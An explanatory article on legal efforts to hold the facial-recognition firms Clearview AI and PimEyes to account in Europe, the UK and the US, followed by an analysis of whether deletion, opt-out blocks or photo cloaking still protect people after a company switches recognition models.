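Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of about €95 million between 2022 and 2024, including a French penalty for ignoring an earlier order. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that EU law applies to it and is not known to have paid any of the fines. American courts generally won't collect a foreign government's penalties. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

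Britain has come closest to a binding ruling, though the process has been slow. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of UK residents' images. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the regulator won its appeal against that ruling.

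A foreign company comes under British law if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* that Clearview's work does. They decided that monitoring can consist of automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no human is watching, and that the law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers. Having foreign police and security agencies as customers did not exempt Clearview.

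Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three grounds: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law's scope. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the regulator wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal, which must still decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

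Clearview AI treats the order as a greater threat than the fine. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company argues having to delete data could end its business. That may be because a scraped photo rarely shows where its subject lives, so the company can't easily separate UK residents' faces from the rest.

PimEyes has been hard to hold to account for a different reason. Biometric Update's *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK as facial recognition web search options grow* notes that the site's terms did not name its owner and gave a contact address in Belize. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO that the company lets users search for anyone without checking that they are looking for their own faces.

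In the United States, the settlement of a group of lawsuits against Clearview would have given victims the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million in January 2024, because Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. For example, if 100,000 people from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 300,000 from elsewhere had shared $51.75 million, they would have received $225, $112.50 and $22.50 each before legal fees.

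A federal appeals court threw out this settlement's approval on 13 July 2026. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, explains that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive one share. All eight original representatives had rejected the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them. The objectors' lawyers at Public Citizen also complained that the settlement in effect made victims endorse the activity they were suing over, since they would profit if Clearview grew.

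The court rejected that broader objection. It found that a settlement could be fair without an order to stop scraping, partly because a trial might have bankrupted Clearview before it paid anyone. A new agreement may therefore pay people a little money without removing their photos from Clearview's database.

Lawsuits and new statutes have still produced the most usable rights. As Hamilton notes, the ACLU's earlier settlement barred Clearview from giving private parties access unless it complied with the Illinois law, and created the opt-out in Illinois. Clearview then extended opt-outs to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it. It had not extended its opt-out to New York, which had no such law, although the state senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

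### After the recognition model is replaced

Cloaking protects a stored photo only as long as the company's model fails to match it to the person. Removal may last longer, depending on what the company removed. Williams and colleagues describe Clearview as storing each image along with its embedding, so the company can run a new model on any photo it has kept.

| What the company has done | After it adopts a new model | After it scrapes a new, unaltered photo |
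|---|---|---|
| Deleted the photo and the embedding | She is still protected | She is exposed again |
| Deleted only the embedding | She is exposed if it processes the photo again | She is exposed again |
| Blocked her from search results | She is protected if it rebuilds the block | She is protected if the photo resembles one she submitted |
| Stored a cloaked photo | She is protected only if the new model also misreads it | She is exposed |

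A company might delete only a person's embedding, the numerical code for their face, and keep the photos. In 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority told Clearview to delete the code for the face of Matthias Marx, a local man who had complained, but did not order it to delete his photos. A company that still has the photos can compute a new code from them, though doing so might be unlawful.

An opt-out block can fail when the company changes its face recognition model, because it has to recompute the block from the picture the person supplied. If the company has deleted that picture to protect the person's privacy, it can't carry the block over, and the person may reappear in the results. PimEyes says it doesn't keep what people send in to opt out.

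Full deletion is therefore the only one of these measures that a new model can't undo, provided the company deletes everything and doesn't collect the person's photos again. Outsiders can't easily check either condition.

Cloaking can also prevent full deletion. If a woman sends Clearview an unaltered selfie, its model may not match it to the cloaked photos of her that the company holds. Clearview would then delete her ordinary photos but keep the cloaked ones, which a later model may recognise. If she sent a cloaked selfie instead, the search would miss her ordinary photos. She can reduce the problem by taking down the cloaked pictures, then sending an unaltered selfie with the web addresses where they appeared.
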